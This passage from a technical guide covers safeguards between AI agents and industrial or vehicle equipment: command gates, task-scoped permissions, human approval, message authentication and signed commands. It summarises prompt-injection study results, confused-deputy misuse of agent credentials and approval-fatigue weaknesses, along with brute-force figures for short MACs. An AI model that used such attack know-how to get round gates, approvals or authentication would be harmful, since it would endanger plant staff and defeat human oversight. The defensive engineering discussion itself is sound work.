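Most of the mistakes in the previous section produced valid commands, which the network carried and the equipment obeyed. A gate is a program between the agent and the network that examines each command and sends it only if it passes every check. A thorough gate asks five questions, in this order:

1. Does the current task allow this tool?
2. Do the inputs have the right type and unit, and are they in range?
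3. Is the change slow enough for the equipment?
4. Is the equipment in a state where the command is safe?
5. Has a person approved it, if the owner requires approval?

The questions come in this order mostly because the later ones take more work to answer. The gate can check the first two using the call and a stored list of limits. The third needs the last speed or position, and the fourth needs fresh readings from the plant. The fifth needs the operator's attention, so it comes last, and the operator never sees a call that has already failed.

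### A pump with its outlet valve closed

Suppose a pump may run at 0 to 1,500 rpm and change speed by at most 50 rpm per second. The pump is stopped when an operator asks the agent to fill a tank. The agent requests an increase to 1,450 rpm over 30 seconds. The pump's outlet valve is closed because a technician shut it that morning.

| Check | What the gate finds | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Tool and task | Filling the tank requires the pump tool | Pass |
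| Type, unit and range | 1,450 is a number, in rpm, between 0 and 1,500 | Pass |
| Rate of change | 1,450 / 30 ≈ 48 rpm a second, under the limit of 50 | Pass |
| Equipment state | The outlet valve is closed, and the rule requires it to be open | Reject |
| Human approval | | Not reached |

Only the state check stops this command. Without it, the operator would see a request to run the correct pump at a normal speed and would probably approve it. The pump would then churn the same trapped water. If it put 5 kW of heat into 20 litres, the temperature would rise by about 3.6 °C a minute, and water at 15 °C would be close to boiling after 24 minutes. The seals might fail well before that.

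Someone who knows the pump has to write the state rule. Operators start many centrifugal pumps with a valve closed to reduce the load on the motor, then open the valve moments later. A rule that the valve must be open would block every normal start of such a pump. A better rule might let the pump run with the valve closed for up to 20 seconds.

For the rate check, the gate has to store the last speed it accepted and the time it did so, and compare each new request with both. If it checked each call separately, an agent could request a 50 rpm increase ten times in one second, and every call would pass.

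The state check depends on accurate, current readings, so the gate should read the valve's position directly from a switch on the valve, without going through the agent or a cache. The valve may still close a second after the check, so the plant also needs limits in the controller or the hardware that keep working after the command is sent.

If the agent is told that its pump command was rejected because the outlet valve is closed, it may try to open the valve. That helps if the technician forgot to reopen it, but could injure someone if the technician is still working on the pipe. Permission to run the pump should therefore not include permission to move the valve.

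### Why ordinary code has to make the decision

Ordinary code that enforces these rules returns the same result for the same input every time, and an engineer can test each rule before relying on it. Precautions written into the agent's instructions failed in the SCADA mock-up tests of 2025.

In *Agentao*, Jin, Jiao and Tong (2026) build an agent program in which the model only proposes actions and the host program decides which to carry out. They don't claim a formal guarantee of safety, since the tools can still be faulty.

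Models are also poor judges of how much caution a request needs. In *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents*, Zhu and Wang (2026) had three open-weight models each read 55 requests and state how a server should handle them. GPT-OSS-120B marked about 86 per cent of the high-risk requests for immediate execution, and Llama 3.3 70B 43 per cent. Qwen3-Next-80B marked none, but an owner who relied on that result would have to retest after every change of model.

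A gate written in code can contain bugs, and it enforces only the rules that someone thought of. It also has to run outside the tool server and be the only route to the equipment, or an attacker can remove or bypass it.

### The Device Context Protocol study

*Device Context Protocol* (Yang, 2026) proposes a standard form for the first two checks, meant for cheap devices such as lamps and small motors. A program called the Bridge runs on a computer connected to the device. It holds a file that lists each command, the permission it requires, and the type, unit and range of each input. The agent's session has a signed token that lists its permissions and expires after a set time. The Bridge rejects a call if the token lacks the required permission or if an input is unknown, of the wrong type or out of range. For some commands, the agent can first request a dry run, which returns a predicted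 result and changes nothing.

The units mainly help the model, because the Bridge includes them in the tool's description. If the model still mixes up Celsius and Fahrenheit, the Bridge can catch the mistake only if the number is out of range. A stricter gate could require the agent to state the unit in each call.

Yang tested the protocol on a smart lamp with three tools, for setting the brightness, setting a text label and rebooting. Five models from DeepSeek, Alibaba, Zhipu and MiniMax each received 60 adversarial prompts three times. They produced 675 usable tool calls, and Yang left out the prompts that produced none.

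Each call then went through four sets of checks: those of the new protocol, plain MCP, IoT-MCP (a version of MCP for small devices), and a well-written interface description in OpenAPI, a format for web services that can also specify ranges, text patterns and permissions. A call counted as rejected only if the checks stopped it before anything reached the lamp.

The results were clearest for reboots, which the agent had no permission to request. The models produced 138 reboot calls. The new protocol and OpenAPI both rejected all of them, while plain MCP and IoT-MCP let them all through.

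Prompt injection led to 160 calls. In 153 of them, the model copied the hostile text into the lamp's label instead of obeying it, and limits on the label's length and characters stopped 118 of these calls. In the other seven, the model obeyed the text and called the reboot tool, and the new protocol rejected all seven because the required permission was missing. In total, the protocol rejected 125 of the 160 calls (78 per cent), the same share as OpenAPI. The two MCP variants rejected 0 to 1 per cent in these categories.

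The checks rejected far fewer calls in two other categories, 11 per cent where the prompt asked for an out-of-range number and 6 per cent where it confused the units. The models had already corrected most of these values. When told to set the brightness to 200, they usually sent 100, which is valid. This is convenient for a lamp, but an operator who types one digit too many when setting a pump's speed might get the maximum without any warning.

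The 78 per cent figure should be treated with caution because Yang changed the rules during the study. In the first run, the protocol couldn't limit a text's length or pattern, and it rejected 30 per cent of the injection calls, against about 50 per cent for OpenAPI. Yang then added both limits and scored the same calls again, which produced the tie. Rules adjusted to known attacks usually do worse on new ones. The paper's numbers also conflict in places. In one passage, the second scoring covers 295 calls and ends in a tie at 50 per cent, figures that probably remain from an earlier, smaller version of the study.

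The result for reboots is firmer but less surprising. The agent's token didn't include permission to reboot, so any gate with a permission list would have rejected those calls. Plain MCP scored zero because its tool schemas have no field for the caller's permissions. An MCP server whose developer had added permission checks in code would have done better.

A lamp is also much simpler than a pump. The protocol's safety rules don't check the rate of change or the state of other equipment, so a Bridge configured with the right range and permission would have sent the 1,450 rpm command to the pump with the closed valve. Yang, who designed the protocol, acknowledges that the study didn't cover closed models such as GPT and Claude.

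The checks added almost no delay. On the same hardware, the median time for a command and its reply was 15.60 milliseconds with the new protocol and 15.59 milliseconds over a bare connection without checks.

### Permissions for a single task

An agent's permanent permissions have to cover everything it may need to do. If a maintenance agent reads reports in the morning and tests pumps in the afternoon, a hostile report could lead it to use the pump tool in the morning, when it only needs to read. Zhu and Wang's system narrows the permissions for each request.

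One way to check a command is to have the server write a short-lived record, called an intent certificate, from the user's own message and not from attachments, web pages or tool replies. If an operator asks for a summary of a contractor's report, the certificate allows only reading and summarising. The server then hides the tool that controls the pumps from the model and rejects any call to it. If the operator asks for pump 2 to run at 60 per cent, the certificate can name the pump and the speed, and the server can reject a call for pump 3.

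A certificate can only remove permissions from the owner's permanent list. If the model that helps write the certificate makes a mistake, the agent may keep more access than the task needs, but it never gains access that the owner withheld.

Zhu and Wang tested the whole system on invented office tasks, such as creating and deleting records. Three open-weight models wrote both the certificates and the calls. In 198 trials with an attack or an ambiguous request, the server carried out no unsafe action. It did accept 40 unsafe calls as drafts for a person to review.

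Most of those drafts resulted from missing details. In 24 of the 40, the certificate had no usable limit on the amount or the type of record. In a separate test, the models correctly identified the kind of action in 73 to 85 per cent of requests, but the exact records and limits in only 18 to 58 per cent. A plant could expect certificates that correctly allow a pump command but don't specify which pump.

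The system also blocked or delayed every one of the 108 legitimate trials, as none finished without a review or a further question. In 36 the result was a draft, and in 67 the model's call was malformed. The absence of unsafe actions is weaker evidence than it looks, because the system let almost nothing through. Zhu and Wang calculated that reading the certificates more strictly would have removed all 40 unsafe drafts, but would also have cut the share of legitimate trials that reached a draft from 33 to 14 per cent.

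The delay came almost entirely from the language models. In tests without a model, the server took a median of 0.18 to 0.25 milliseconds with certificates, depending on how it produced them, and 0.17 milliseconds without them. With a model, the slowest 5 per cent of trials took at least 10 to 50 seconds, depending on the model. A plant could avoid most of this delay by letting operators pick from a short menu of tasks, such as "fill the tank", with permissions that an engineer wrote in advance. The menu wouldn't cover unusual requests, but a person should probably look at those anyway.

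### Rules about combinations of commands

Two commands can each be safe and still do damage together. For example, a task may allow the agent to close a valve and to start the pump behind it, but not to start the pump while the valve is closed. A policy engine, a program that applies written rules to facts about the tools, the task and the earlier steps, can check for such combinations.

*ToolGuardian* (Ravindran and Deochake, 2026) compares three ways of building a checker: formal logic rules, hand-written code, and a language model given the same facts and a written policy. All three correctly classified all 20 test scenarios, eight of which involved several steps, such as reading private data and then contacting an outside server.

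The test was small, and the researchers designed the scenarios alongside the rules. They say the result shows that the rules match their specification, not how the engine would handle unfamiliar cases. Removing the rules about combinations made the results substantially worse.

The language model was the most expensive of the three checkers. For each decision, it processed about 2,750 tokens (word fragments) of input and generated almost 590. A shorter policy halved the input but made the model less accurate. The model's decisions were also harder to audit than those of the logic version, which can list the rules behind a rejection. Since all three did equally well, a plant operator has little reason to pay for the language model.

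ToolGuardian also examines tools before anyone uses them. On 16 tools, half of them malicious, the logic rules, the language model and the hand-written code each reached at best 88 per cent accuracy, using the tool's description, its operating-system calls and a trial run. Adding source-code analysis lowered accuracy to 81 per cent for the first two and 69 per cent for the hand-written code. The analysis had revealed powerful functions in harmless tools too, and none of the three versions then admitted any harmless tool without restrictions. A harmless tool for programming PLCs would have the same problem, because it needs powerful functions to work.

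### Least privilege on a truck's CAN bus

Permission lists can also protect a vehicle. A CAN message doesn't identify its sender, but the operating system of the transmitting computer can identify the app that made the request. Lindblad and Papacosta (2025) built such lists for a truck's infotainment unit in their master's thesis at Chalmers University of Technology, *Enhancing the Security of Android-Based Infotainment Systems*. Previously, two Android permissions gave an app full read and write access to the CAN bus, so a navigation app that needed the truck's speed could also read everything else.

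In the new design, a configuration file lists which apps may read or write each named signal or range of message labels. Apps must send their requests to a service that checks this list, and a separate ECU connects the unit to the vehicle's buses. An agent on such a unit could have permission to write the cabin temperature and nothing else. This follows the principle of least privilege, which is to give each program only the access it needs.

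The checks raised the average time for sending a message by 48 per cent, from 0.356 to 0.527 milliseconds. Reading time rose from 0.137 to 0.141 milliseconds. Lindblad and Papacosta consider both differences negligible because the unit has no strict timing requirements. They measured at 100 messages a second, while the unit normally sends about four.

The lists control which app may use a label or signal, but not which values it may send, so something else would still have to do the later checks. A carelessly written list also protects very little. One sample rule in the thesis lets an app read any label in a range of about a million. The unit also doesn't check the configuration file's structure before using it, so a faulty or malicious file could grant unintended access. The thesis suggests adding that check.

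### Read-only and destructive labels

The developer of an MCP server can give a tool four yes-or-no labels that describe what it does (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

| Label | Meaning | If the developer leaves it out |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only | The tool changes nothing | Assume it may change something |
| Destructive | A change may delete or overwrite something | Assume it may |
| Idempotent | Repeating the same call has no further effect | Assume it may have one |
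| Open-world | The tool deals with outside systems | Assume it does |

The defaults are cautious, and the labels can be useful on a control network. For example, an agent's program could use the idempotent label to decide whether to retry after a timeout. A tool that sets a pump's speed could have this label, but a tool that adds 5 litres of disinfectant should not.

But under the protocol, every label is only a hint. The server's developer writes it, and nothing guarantees that it is true, so a hostile server can put a read-only label on a tool that starts a pump. The specification therefore requires the agent's program to treat labels as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. Salesforce's *General Best Practices*, a guide for developers of tool servers, adds that some client programs don't read the labels or don't act on them.

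A gate can use the labels safely if they only make it stricter. It could require approval whenever a tool is labeled "destructive", but it should allow a call without approval only if the owner's own list permits it. Accurate labels also save time. Salesforce warns that a query tool without a read-only label causes needless confirmation prompts.

### What a human approver catches

A person can catch mistakes that no rule covers. For example, the operator knows that the request was for pump 2 and that a colleague is cleaning the tank, and may remember that pump 3 made a strange noise last night. An engineer could write a rule for each of these facts, but nobody can list every such fact in advance.

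The operator also needs to know what the command will do. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) notes that the information needed to judge an action may not be in the action itself. For example, "Set pump 2 to 1,450 rpm" contains no information about the valve. A better prompt would show the current and requested speeds, the valve's position and the age of that reading.

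*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found that current products usually prompt the user with a raw command on a single line, which gives the least information of the designs the paper compares.

Repetition makes even good approval prompts less effective. If an operator must approve every write and the agent is right 99.9 per cent of the time, a wrong command appears about once in 1,000 prompts. By then the operator has approved hundreds of correct commands and has probably stopped reading the prompts.

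Surveys and incident reports from ordinary computer use suggest this happens quickly. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) surveyed 16 people who use AI agents. Thirteen said they chose "Always Allow" to get rid of prompts, and only three said they read prompts carefully. The sample is small, and no participants were reported to run an industrial plant.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 incident reports about agents and files, and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the approval prompt hadn't made the action's effect clear; some reports fell into both groups. In the SCADA mock-up where hostile text started a pump, the user had also let the agent act without asking, by choosing "always accept" earlier.

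Repeated approvals are poor evidence that the operator trusts the agent. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, concludes that they may come from habit, fatigue or the need to keep working. An approval gate that switches off after a hundred approvals could therefore give the agent permanent permission because the operator was tired.

### Asking less often

The earlier checks can reject impossible commands automatically, and the owner can exempt routine ones from approval. If the tank's pump normally runs between 600 and 900 rpm, the gate might send commands in that range automatically and request approval for higher speeds. Changes to a PLC's program should always need approval because they are harder to undo. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests stronger warnings or a second confirmation for actions that are hard to reverse.

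An operator can also approve a whole plan instead of each step. For example, the plan might be to fill the tank to 90 per cent within the next hour, using pump 2 at no more than 900 rpm. The gate then blocks any command outside those limits. The operator makes one decision instead of perhaps twenty, but the plan can become wrong if somebody closes a valve halfway through, so the state check still has to run before every command.

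People use narrower permissions when a program offers them. In the *Options, Not Clicks* experiment, participants chose a limited permission 3.5 times as often with the researchers' design as with the ordinary prompt. They could state limits in plain terms, such as never opening files outside one folder. The industrial equivalent would be permission to run one pump, at up to a set speed, until the end of the shift.

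Some designs estimate the risk of each action and ask a person to approve only the dangerous ones. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* calls this the only approach claimed to offer both few prompts and high security, but found no product that had adopted it by May 2026. On a control network, the estimate would also have to account for the state of the physical process, since a harmless pump speed can become dangerous after a valve closes.

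Approval must also apply to the exact command the gate sends. The system that Zhu and Wang's certificates are built on stores a fingerprint of the reviewed command, so a later change to the target or the amount invalidates the review. It can also check whether the relevant state has changed since the review. If the operator takes four minutes to answer a prompt about the pump, the gate should reread the valve's position before sending the command.

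## Authentication: proving who sent a command

Someone who connects a laptop to the control network can bypass the gate, so the pump or brake controller needs its own way to reject commands. Authentication requires the sender to prove that it holds a particular secret. A sender can attach proof to every message, which suits signals that repeat a hundred times a second. A diagnostic tool or engineering workstation usually provides proof once, at the start of a session.

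### How an ECU authenticates a message

AUTOSAR, a partnership of carmakers and suppliers that writes shared software standards, defines a method called Secure Onboard Communication (SecOC). AUTOSAR's *Specification of Secure Onboard Communication Protocol* (2024) relies mainly on a message authentication code (MAC), a short value that only a holder of a secret key can calculate. The sending and receiving ECUs share the key, which AUTOSAR says should be at least 128 bits long. Both also keep a freshness counter that goes up with every message.

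Suppose an ECU is about to send its 1,000th protected road-speed message:

1. It joins together a number that identifies this kind of message, the speed data and the full counter value, 1,000.
2. It runs the result and the secret key through a standard algorithm, which produces a 128-bit MAC.
3. It sends the speed data, the last 8 bits of the counter and the first 24 bits of the MAC, then adds one to its counter.
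4. The receiver works out the full counter value from those 8 bits and its own record. It calculates the MAC with its own copy of the key and compares the first 24 bits with those in the message. If they match, it passes the speed to the control software. If not, it normally discards the message.

These lengths come from the first of AUTOSAR's three standard profiles. The shortened counter and MAC take up 32 bits, half the data in a classic CAN frame (*CANTO*, 2019), leaving four bytes for the speed. A manufacturer that needs all eight bytes can send the MAC in a separate frame, but this adds traffic to the bus.

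The counter protects against replay, in which an attacker records a genuine message and sends it again later. Without a counter, an attacker could record a message reporting a speed of zero while the car was parked and replay it on a motorway, where its MAC would still be valid.

Suppose the attacker replays message 1,000 when the real sender has reached 1,500. The last 8 bits of 1,000 are 232 in decimal. The next counter value after 1,500 that ends in those bits is 1,512, so the receiver calculates the MAC for 1,512. The replayed message carries the MAC for 1,000, so the two almost certainly differ and the receiver discards the message.

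The full counter has to be much longer than 8 bits for this to work. At one message every 10 ms, an 8-bit counter would start again after 2.56 seconds, and recorded messages would become valid again. A 32-bit counter would last about 497 days of continuous operation. AUTOSAR requires the counter never to run out while the same key is in use. The sender and receivers also have to agree on the count after a restart or a flat battery, which takes extra software. One of the three profiles is for systems that can't keep a counter synchronised. It has no counter, so it doesn't protect against replay.

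### How much protection 24 bits give

An attacker without the key can only guess the MAC. There are 2²⁴ possible values, so a blind forgery succeeds once in about 16.8 million tries. At 100 tries a second, that takes:

16,777,216 / 100 ≈ 168,000 seconds ≈ 47 hours on average

An attacker might guess correctly sooner, but the chance of doing so in the first hour is only about 2 per cent. Each correct guess gets only one message accepted. For a repeating signal such as road speed, the next genuine message replaces the forged value within milliseconds. A forged command to unlock the doors needs to be accepted only once, so such commands should have a longer MAC. AUTOSAR notes that NIST considers 64 bits or more sufficient against guessing. A 64-bit MAC would fill a classic CAN frame, but newer versions of CAN have room for it.

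The manufacturer's settings can make a forgery more likely to succeed. After a failed check, a receiver can try the next valid counter value in case its counter is out of step. If it tries four values for each message, a forgery succeeds once in about 4.2 million tries, and the average time to success falls to under 12 hours. An attacker who filled a 500 kbit/s bus with guesses, at about 3,700 frames a second, would succeed in about 76 minutes on average, even if the receiver tries only one value per message. This would block nearly all the car's other messages and give an ECU that counts failed checks plenty of warning. AUTOSAR also specifies an override that makes a receiver accept messages despite a failed check, and a manufacturer should make sure it is off before selling the car.

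Sharing a key creates a different problem, because any ECU that can check a MAC can also produce one. An attacker who takes over one of five ECUs that share a key can pose as any of the other four. *Robust Multicast Origin Authentication in MACsec and CANsec for Automotive Scenarios* (2025) calls this a masquerade attack and proposes an extra layer that lets receivers verify which key holder sent a message. A stricter check would let fewer forgeries through but might also discard more genuine messages.

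Digital signatures would stop receivers from forging the sender's commands, because the sender signs with a private key and the receivers hold only a public one, which can't produce signatures. AUTOSAR allows them, but signatures can't be shortened the way SecOC shortens a MAC. A common type is 64 bytes long, which would fill a frame of CAN FD, a newer version of CAN, and leave no room for the data.

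SecOC prevents a dongle without the key from forging protected signals. It protects much less if the AI agent runs on an ECU that has the key, such as an infotainment unit, because that ECU will calculate a valid MAC for any value the agent tells it to send.

### Unlocking an ECU for a diagnostic tool

Message authentication also doesn't determine who may run a diagnostic routine. Gardiner and Ohr (2024), in *Unlocking the Potential of Seed-Key Exchange Guide*, written for the US trucking association NMFTA, point out that workshops would still need diagnostics even if a truck blocked every forged signal. Diagnostic requests could almost certainly still be sent through the truck's connection points. ECUs therefore protect their more powerful functions with a separate check on the diagnostic tool.

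The older check in UDS, the workshop command set, uses a seed and a key. The tool sends an unlock request, and the ECU replies with a seed, a number that should be random. The tool puts the seed through a secret calculation and returns the result, called the key. The ECU does the same calculation and unlocks if the results match. A fresh seed each time prevents replay, as the counter does in SecOC, but only if nobody can predict the seed. *From ECU to VSOC* (2025), a study of UDS monitoring, cites a 2024 vulnerability report about predictable seeds in the blind-spot sensor ECU of a Nissan Altima.

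The secret calculation is the weak point because both the ECU and the diagnostic software contain it, so anyone who extracts it from one copy can unlock every ECU of that type. Gardiner and Ohr explain that engineers originally meant the method to prevent piracy rather than attacks. The strength of the calculation also varies a lot. *Hacking automotive diagnostics services*, by it4sec, summarises tests in which researchers broke two simple algorithms in 38 minutes and four hours, but failed to break a third that they suspected of using AES-128, a standard encryption algorithm.

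Newer versions of UDS add an Authentication service that can use certificates. The tool holds a private key that it never sends, and a certificate in which the manufacturer or another authority vouches for the matching public key. The ECU sends a random challenge, the tool signs it, and the ECU verifies the signature with the public key. An attacker who opens the ECU finds nothing that would let another tool pass this check. Each workshop can also have its own certificate, with its own permissions and expiry date.

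A successful login doesn't prove that every later request comes from the same tool. Gardiner and Ohr describe malware on a maintenance laptop that waits until the genuine diagnostic software has unlocked an ECU, then sends its own requests in the open session. According to Embedded Computing Design's *New UDS Authentication*, the newer service can also create session keys to protect the messages that follow. The keys should keep other devices on the bus out of the session, but malware that controls the diagnostic software can still send requests through it.

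A practical drawback of certificates is that whoever issues them decides who may repair the vehicle. Gardiner and Ohr advise truck fleets to ensure that authentication works offline and, ideally, that the fleet itself can authorise tools. The wider dispute over repairers' access is a matter for regulators. Fleets typically keep trucks for up to 15 years, so seed-and-key access will remain in use for a long time.

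### Secure gateways

A secure gateway sits between the diagnostic port and the ECUs and checks the tool once for the whole car. *The Vehicle May Be Sick* (2026) describes two tools used on the same car. The cheap OBDSCAN4.0 can't authenticate itself to the gateway, so it can read fault codes, ECU information and sensor values but do little else. The G-Scan3, from an affiliate of Hyundai Motor Group, can authenticate itself on Hyundai and Kia cars, which lets it also change an ECU's configuration, run actuator tests and calibrate sensors.

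An agent connected through the cheaper tool would face the same restrictions, whatever commands it produced, so the gateway is a useful limit for owners who only want an assistant to explain a warning light. If a workshop instead connects its agent to the authenticated tool, the gateway accepts the agent's requests as coming from an authorised tester. It can't distinguish an actuator test chosen by a mechanic from one chosen by a language model.

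### Secured industrial protocols

Most of the common industrial protocols have secured versions. Several of these use TLS, the protocol that protects web traffic. TLS authenticates the two ends with certificates and then protects every message between them.

| Protocol | Secured version | How the sender proves itself |
|---|---|---|
| OPC UA | Built in | A certificate for the program, plus a password, certificate or token for the user |
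| EtherNet/IP, common on Rockwell controllers | CIP Security | TLS with certificates or a shared key |
| Modbus/TCP | Modbus/TCP Security | TLS with certificates, which can include the sender's role |
| DNP3, common at power and water utilities | Secure Authentication | A MAC on requests that the device treats as critical |

OPC UA offers three security modes. "None" gives no protection, "Sign" shows who sent each message and whether anyone changed it, and "SignAndEncrypt" also keeps the content secret. For a pump command, signing matters much more than secrecy, since an eavesdropper who learns the pump's speed can't do much with it.

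Owners often don't realise that they can sign messages without encrypting them, which keeps the traffic readable. Help Net Security's *Why secure OT protocols still struggle to catch on* (2026) reports on interviews that CISA held with plant owners and operators in five sectors, including water, energy and chemicals. Many assumed that secure communication means encrypting everything, and worried that they would no longer be able to monitor their networks or find faults.

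### How widely owners use them

The best available counts of industrial hosts that offer TLS come from scans of the public internet. For *Missed Opportunities* (2022), Dahlmanns, Lohmöller and colleagues searched all IPv4 addresses in 2021 for ten industrial protocols. Only 0.4 per cent of the hosts with traditional protocols offered TLS. They found no TLS on the 30,083 Modbus hosts. Five DNP3 hosts offered TLS and about 500 did not. For EtherNet/IP, 111 hosts did and 1,613 did not.

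TLS was more common with newer protocols, at 7.2 per cent, but that group includes messaging protocols that consumer devices also use. Of the hosts with TLS, 42 per cent had security problems such as outdated algorithms or certificates shared between many devices.

A controller that responds to anyone on the internet probably belongs to a careless owner, so these figures may overstate the problem at well-run plants. They could also understate it, because an owner who trusts the plant's internal network has even less reason to secure the traffic on it. The scans are five years old.

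OPC UA has security built in, but owners still have to configure it properly. An earlier scan of 1,114 servers, reported in *Easing the Conscience with OPC UA* (Dahlmanns, Lohmöller and colleagues, 2020), found problems with 92 per cent of them. About a quarter offered no security. Three quarters offered signing, with or without encryption, but most of these also offered the unprotected mode. Only 16 servers required algorithms that were still considered strong. The rest let clients connect with something weaker. A developer who wants an agent's tool server working quickly might well choose the mode that needs no certificates.

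CISA's interviews explain some of this reluctance. Upgrading a component for secure communication can cost as much as the original component, and some suppliers also charge a licence fee. Owners also have to train staff and manage certificates, and an expired certificate can stop a plant. Many preferred to spend the money on network segmentation and monitoring, whose costs they could predict. MeriTalk's *CISA Guides OT Operators to Ease Security Costs, Complexity* adds concerns about delay, bandwidth and compatibility between products.

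According to CISA, secure versions of industrial protocols have existed for more than two decades, but some are newer. Dahlmanns and colleagues date the TLS version of EtherNet/IP to 2015 and that of Modbus to 2018. Equipment installed before those dates may still have years of service left.

*Why secure industrial communication depends on deployment as well* (SA Instrumentation & Control, 2026) reports a similar view from four industry bodies, including those behind OPC UA and CIP Security. They say that security depends on how owners configure and maintain a protocol, and that older systems still need segmentation and physical safeguards.

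### One secret in thousands of devices

Authentication fails if an attacker gets the key, and the damage is much worse if many devices share it. In the best-known industrial example, Siemens gave its S7-1200 and S7-1500 controllers a built-in private key in 2013 that was shared by every PLC in a product family. Siemens later said that there was no practical way to distribute individual keys to industrial controllers at the time, and that the extra work for customers would not have been justifiable.

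In 2022, Siemens and the security company Claroty disclosed that an attacker could extract the key from a single PLC. Claroty's *The Race to Native Code Execution in PLCs* reports that the company's researchers did this and used the key to bypass all four of the controllers' access protection levels. With the key and a copy of a plant's project file, an attacker could recover stored passwords. An attacker between a PLC and its engineering workstation could read and change the traffic between them. CISA's *Siemens SIMATIC S7-1200 and S7-1500 CPU Families* rates the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10. Siemens said it knew of no incidents but considered misuse increasingly likely.

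Siemens' remedy was to stop relying on the shared key. With version 17 or later of its programming software and matching firmware, each PLC has its own password to protect its confidential data and uses TLS for connections to workstations and operator screens. After installing the firmware, an engineer also has to update the PLC's hardware configuration in the project and load it into the controller. If a plant skips this step, the PLC may still have the old weakness even though the plant's records show the new firmware version.

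The same mistake appears in the insurance dongles of 2015, which all contained the same administrator key. The OPC UA scan also found several hundred devices on different networks with the same certificate. Seed-and-key access has much the same weakness when one secret calculation unlocks every ECU of a type. If each device has its own key, a leaked key exposes only that device, but somebody has to create, store and eventually replace thousands of keys.

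### Authentic commands that are wrong

Even perfect authentication would not have protected the pump with the closed outlet valve. Suppose an operator logs in to an agent with a certificate, the agent logs in to its tool server, and the server connects over TLS to the SCADA system, which connects over TLS to the PLC. If the agent requests 1,450 rpm, every connection is authentic and every message arrives unaltered, but the pump still overheats because the valve is closed.

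The PLC in this example also receives very little information about who is responsible for the command. It checks the SCADA system's certificate, not the operator's or the agent's, so it logs the command as coming from the SCADA system. The proposed MCP extension AttestMCP wouldn't change this, because its message codes aren't passed beyond the tool server.

An attacker who takes over a tool server can send any command its credentials authorize. The attacker doesn't have to steal or break a key, because the server already uses it for every command. The SCADA gateway in Booz Allen's laboratory was a weak point for the same reason. Hostile text can have a similar effect without a break-in, by leading the agent to use its own valid credentials for the attacker's purpose. Security researchers call a program tricked in this way a confused deputy.

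The owner could limit this borrowed authority by giving the agent its own identity, issuing credentials that last for only one task, or requiring an approver's digital signature on each command. The table compares these three changes for the tank-filling agent, assuming that the agent is allowed to set pump 2's speed and that something beyond the tool server checks the signature.

| What goes wrong | Separate identity for the agent | Credential for one task | Signature on the exact command |
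|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile text leads the agent to start pump 3 | Stops it, if the agent has rights only to pump 2 | Stops it, if the credential names pump 2 | Stops it, if the approver notices |
| The tool server sends 100 per cent instead of 20 | No effect | No effect during the task | Stops it |
| A false reading makes full speed look safe | No effect | No effect | Little effect, if the approver sees the same reading |
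| An attacker uses a stolen credential the next day | Limits it to the agent's rights | Stops it | Stops it |

### A separate identity for the agent

The simplest setup is for the agent to use the operator's login, but then it can do everything the operator can, and the log doesn't show which of them sent a command. A separate account fixes both problems. OPC UA servers can set permissions for each variable and user, so the agent's account could be allowed to write pump 2's speed setpoint and only read everything else. If the agent misbehaves, the owner can disable its account without locking the operators out.

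When a write is authenticated with the agent's certificate, staff can also match it more easily to the agent's records, which helps them distinguish it from an attacker's script.

DigiCert (2025) recommends giving AI agents certificates and their own identities, as with people and devices. DigiCert has a commercial interest in this because it sells certificates, but the advice follows ordinary practice for any program that can change equipment.

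The agent's identity belongs to whichever program holds the private key, usually the tool server rather than the model. An attacker who controls the server can therefore send commands as the agent. If the server also stores the operator's password, the attacker can act as the operator as well, and giving the agent a separate identity provides no protection. Older devices may not be able to use the identity at all. A plain Modbus request has no field for a user, so the last device on the path that can verify certificates has to check the agent's permissions and forward only permitted commands.

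### Credentials that expire with the task

An agent with a permanent credential can write to the plant at any time. If it receives a new credential for each task, and has 20 five-minute tasks a day, it can write for only 100 minutes, or about 7 per cent of the day. A short-lived credential that leaks into a log file will usually have expired before anyone finds it. Short-lived credentials also fit the zero-trust approach in guidance that CISA (2026) and its partners published in April, which does not trust a device just because it is on the right network.

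The 7 per cent overstates the benefit somewhat, because attacks don't arrive at random times. If the contractor's report with the hidden instruction is part of the pump task, the agent reads it while its credential is valid. An attacker who has taken over the tool server can wait for the next task, as the malware on Gardiner and Ohr's maintenance laptop waits for the next unlocked session.

Who issues the credential matters more than how long it lasts. If the agent can request a new credential whenever the old one expires, hostile text can cause it to do so. A separate program should issue credentials only after an operator starts a task, and each credential should specify the equipment and time period it covers.

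Expiry can also cause accidents. If the agent's credential expires while the pump is filling the tank, the agent can no longer slow the pump. The owner could let the agent keep permission to stop the pump, where stopping is safe, or have the PLC end the filling by itself. Some older controllers also lack an accurate clock and can't check whether a credential has expired, so a newer device in front of them has to do it.

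### A signature on the exact command

A signature can stop a compromised tool server from changing a command after the operator approves it, which ordinary approval can't. The operator's device displays "pump 2, 20 per cent, once, before 14:05" and signs exactly that text with a private key that neither the agent nor the tool server can use. A device close to the PLC checks the signature before passing on the command. If the server changes the speed, the signature no longer matches. The words "once" and "before 14:05" prevent replay, as SecOC's counter does. Without them, the server could keep the signed command and send it again when the tank is full.

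The fingerprint in Zhu and Wang's system also detects a change made after review, but the program that stores the fingerprint must be trustworthy. A signature lets a separate device check the approval even if every program in between is hostile.

This only works if the display is also independent. If the tool server controls the screen, it can show 20 per cent while the operator's device signs a command for 100. An operator's phone or a small dedicated terminal would be safer than a window on the computer that runs the agent.

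The approver also has to understand the command, so signing a named pump and speed is better than signing a Modbus register number. The checking device can then translate the command for the PLC, but an engineer has to keep the device's register map up to date. Few existing PLCs could check the signature themselves, so the command would probably still be unprotected on the cable between the checking device and the PLC. Anyone with access to that cable could bypass the signature check, so the checking device belongs in the same locked cabinet as the PLC.

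An operator who signs 50 commands a day will eventually sign a bad one without noticing, and the signature will prove only who approved it. Signing a plan with limits on pump, speed and time takes less effort, but a compromised server could then send any command within those limits. An emergency stop should never have to wait for a signature, and it makes sense to sign commands individually only for changes that are rare and hard to undo, such as loading a new PLC program.

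## Signed firmware and protected controller programs

New firmware (class 4) and new control programs (class 3) stay on a device after the session that installed them has ended and the sender's credential has expired, so the device should check the file as well as the sender. A digital signature lets the device check the file even if it arrives through a hijacked adapter or a compromised tool server, because neither can change the file without invalidating the signature.

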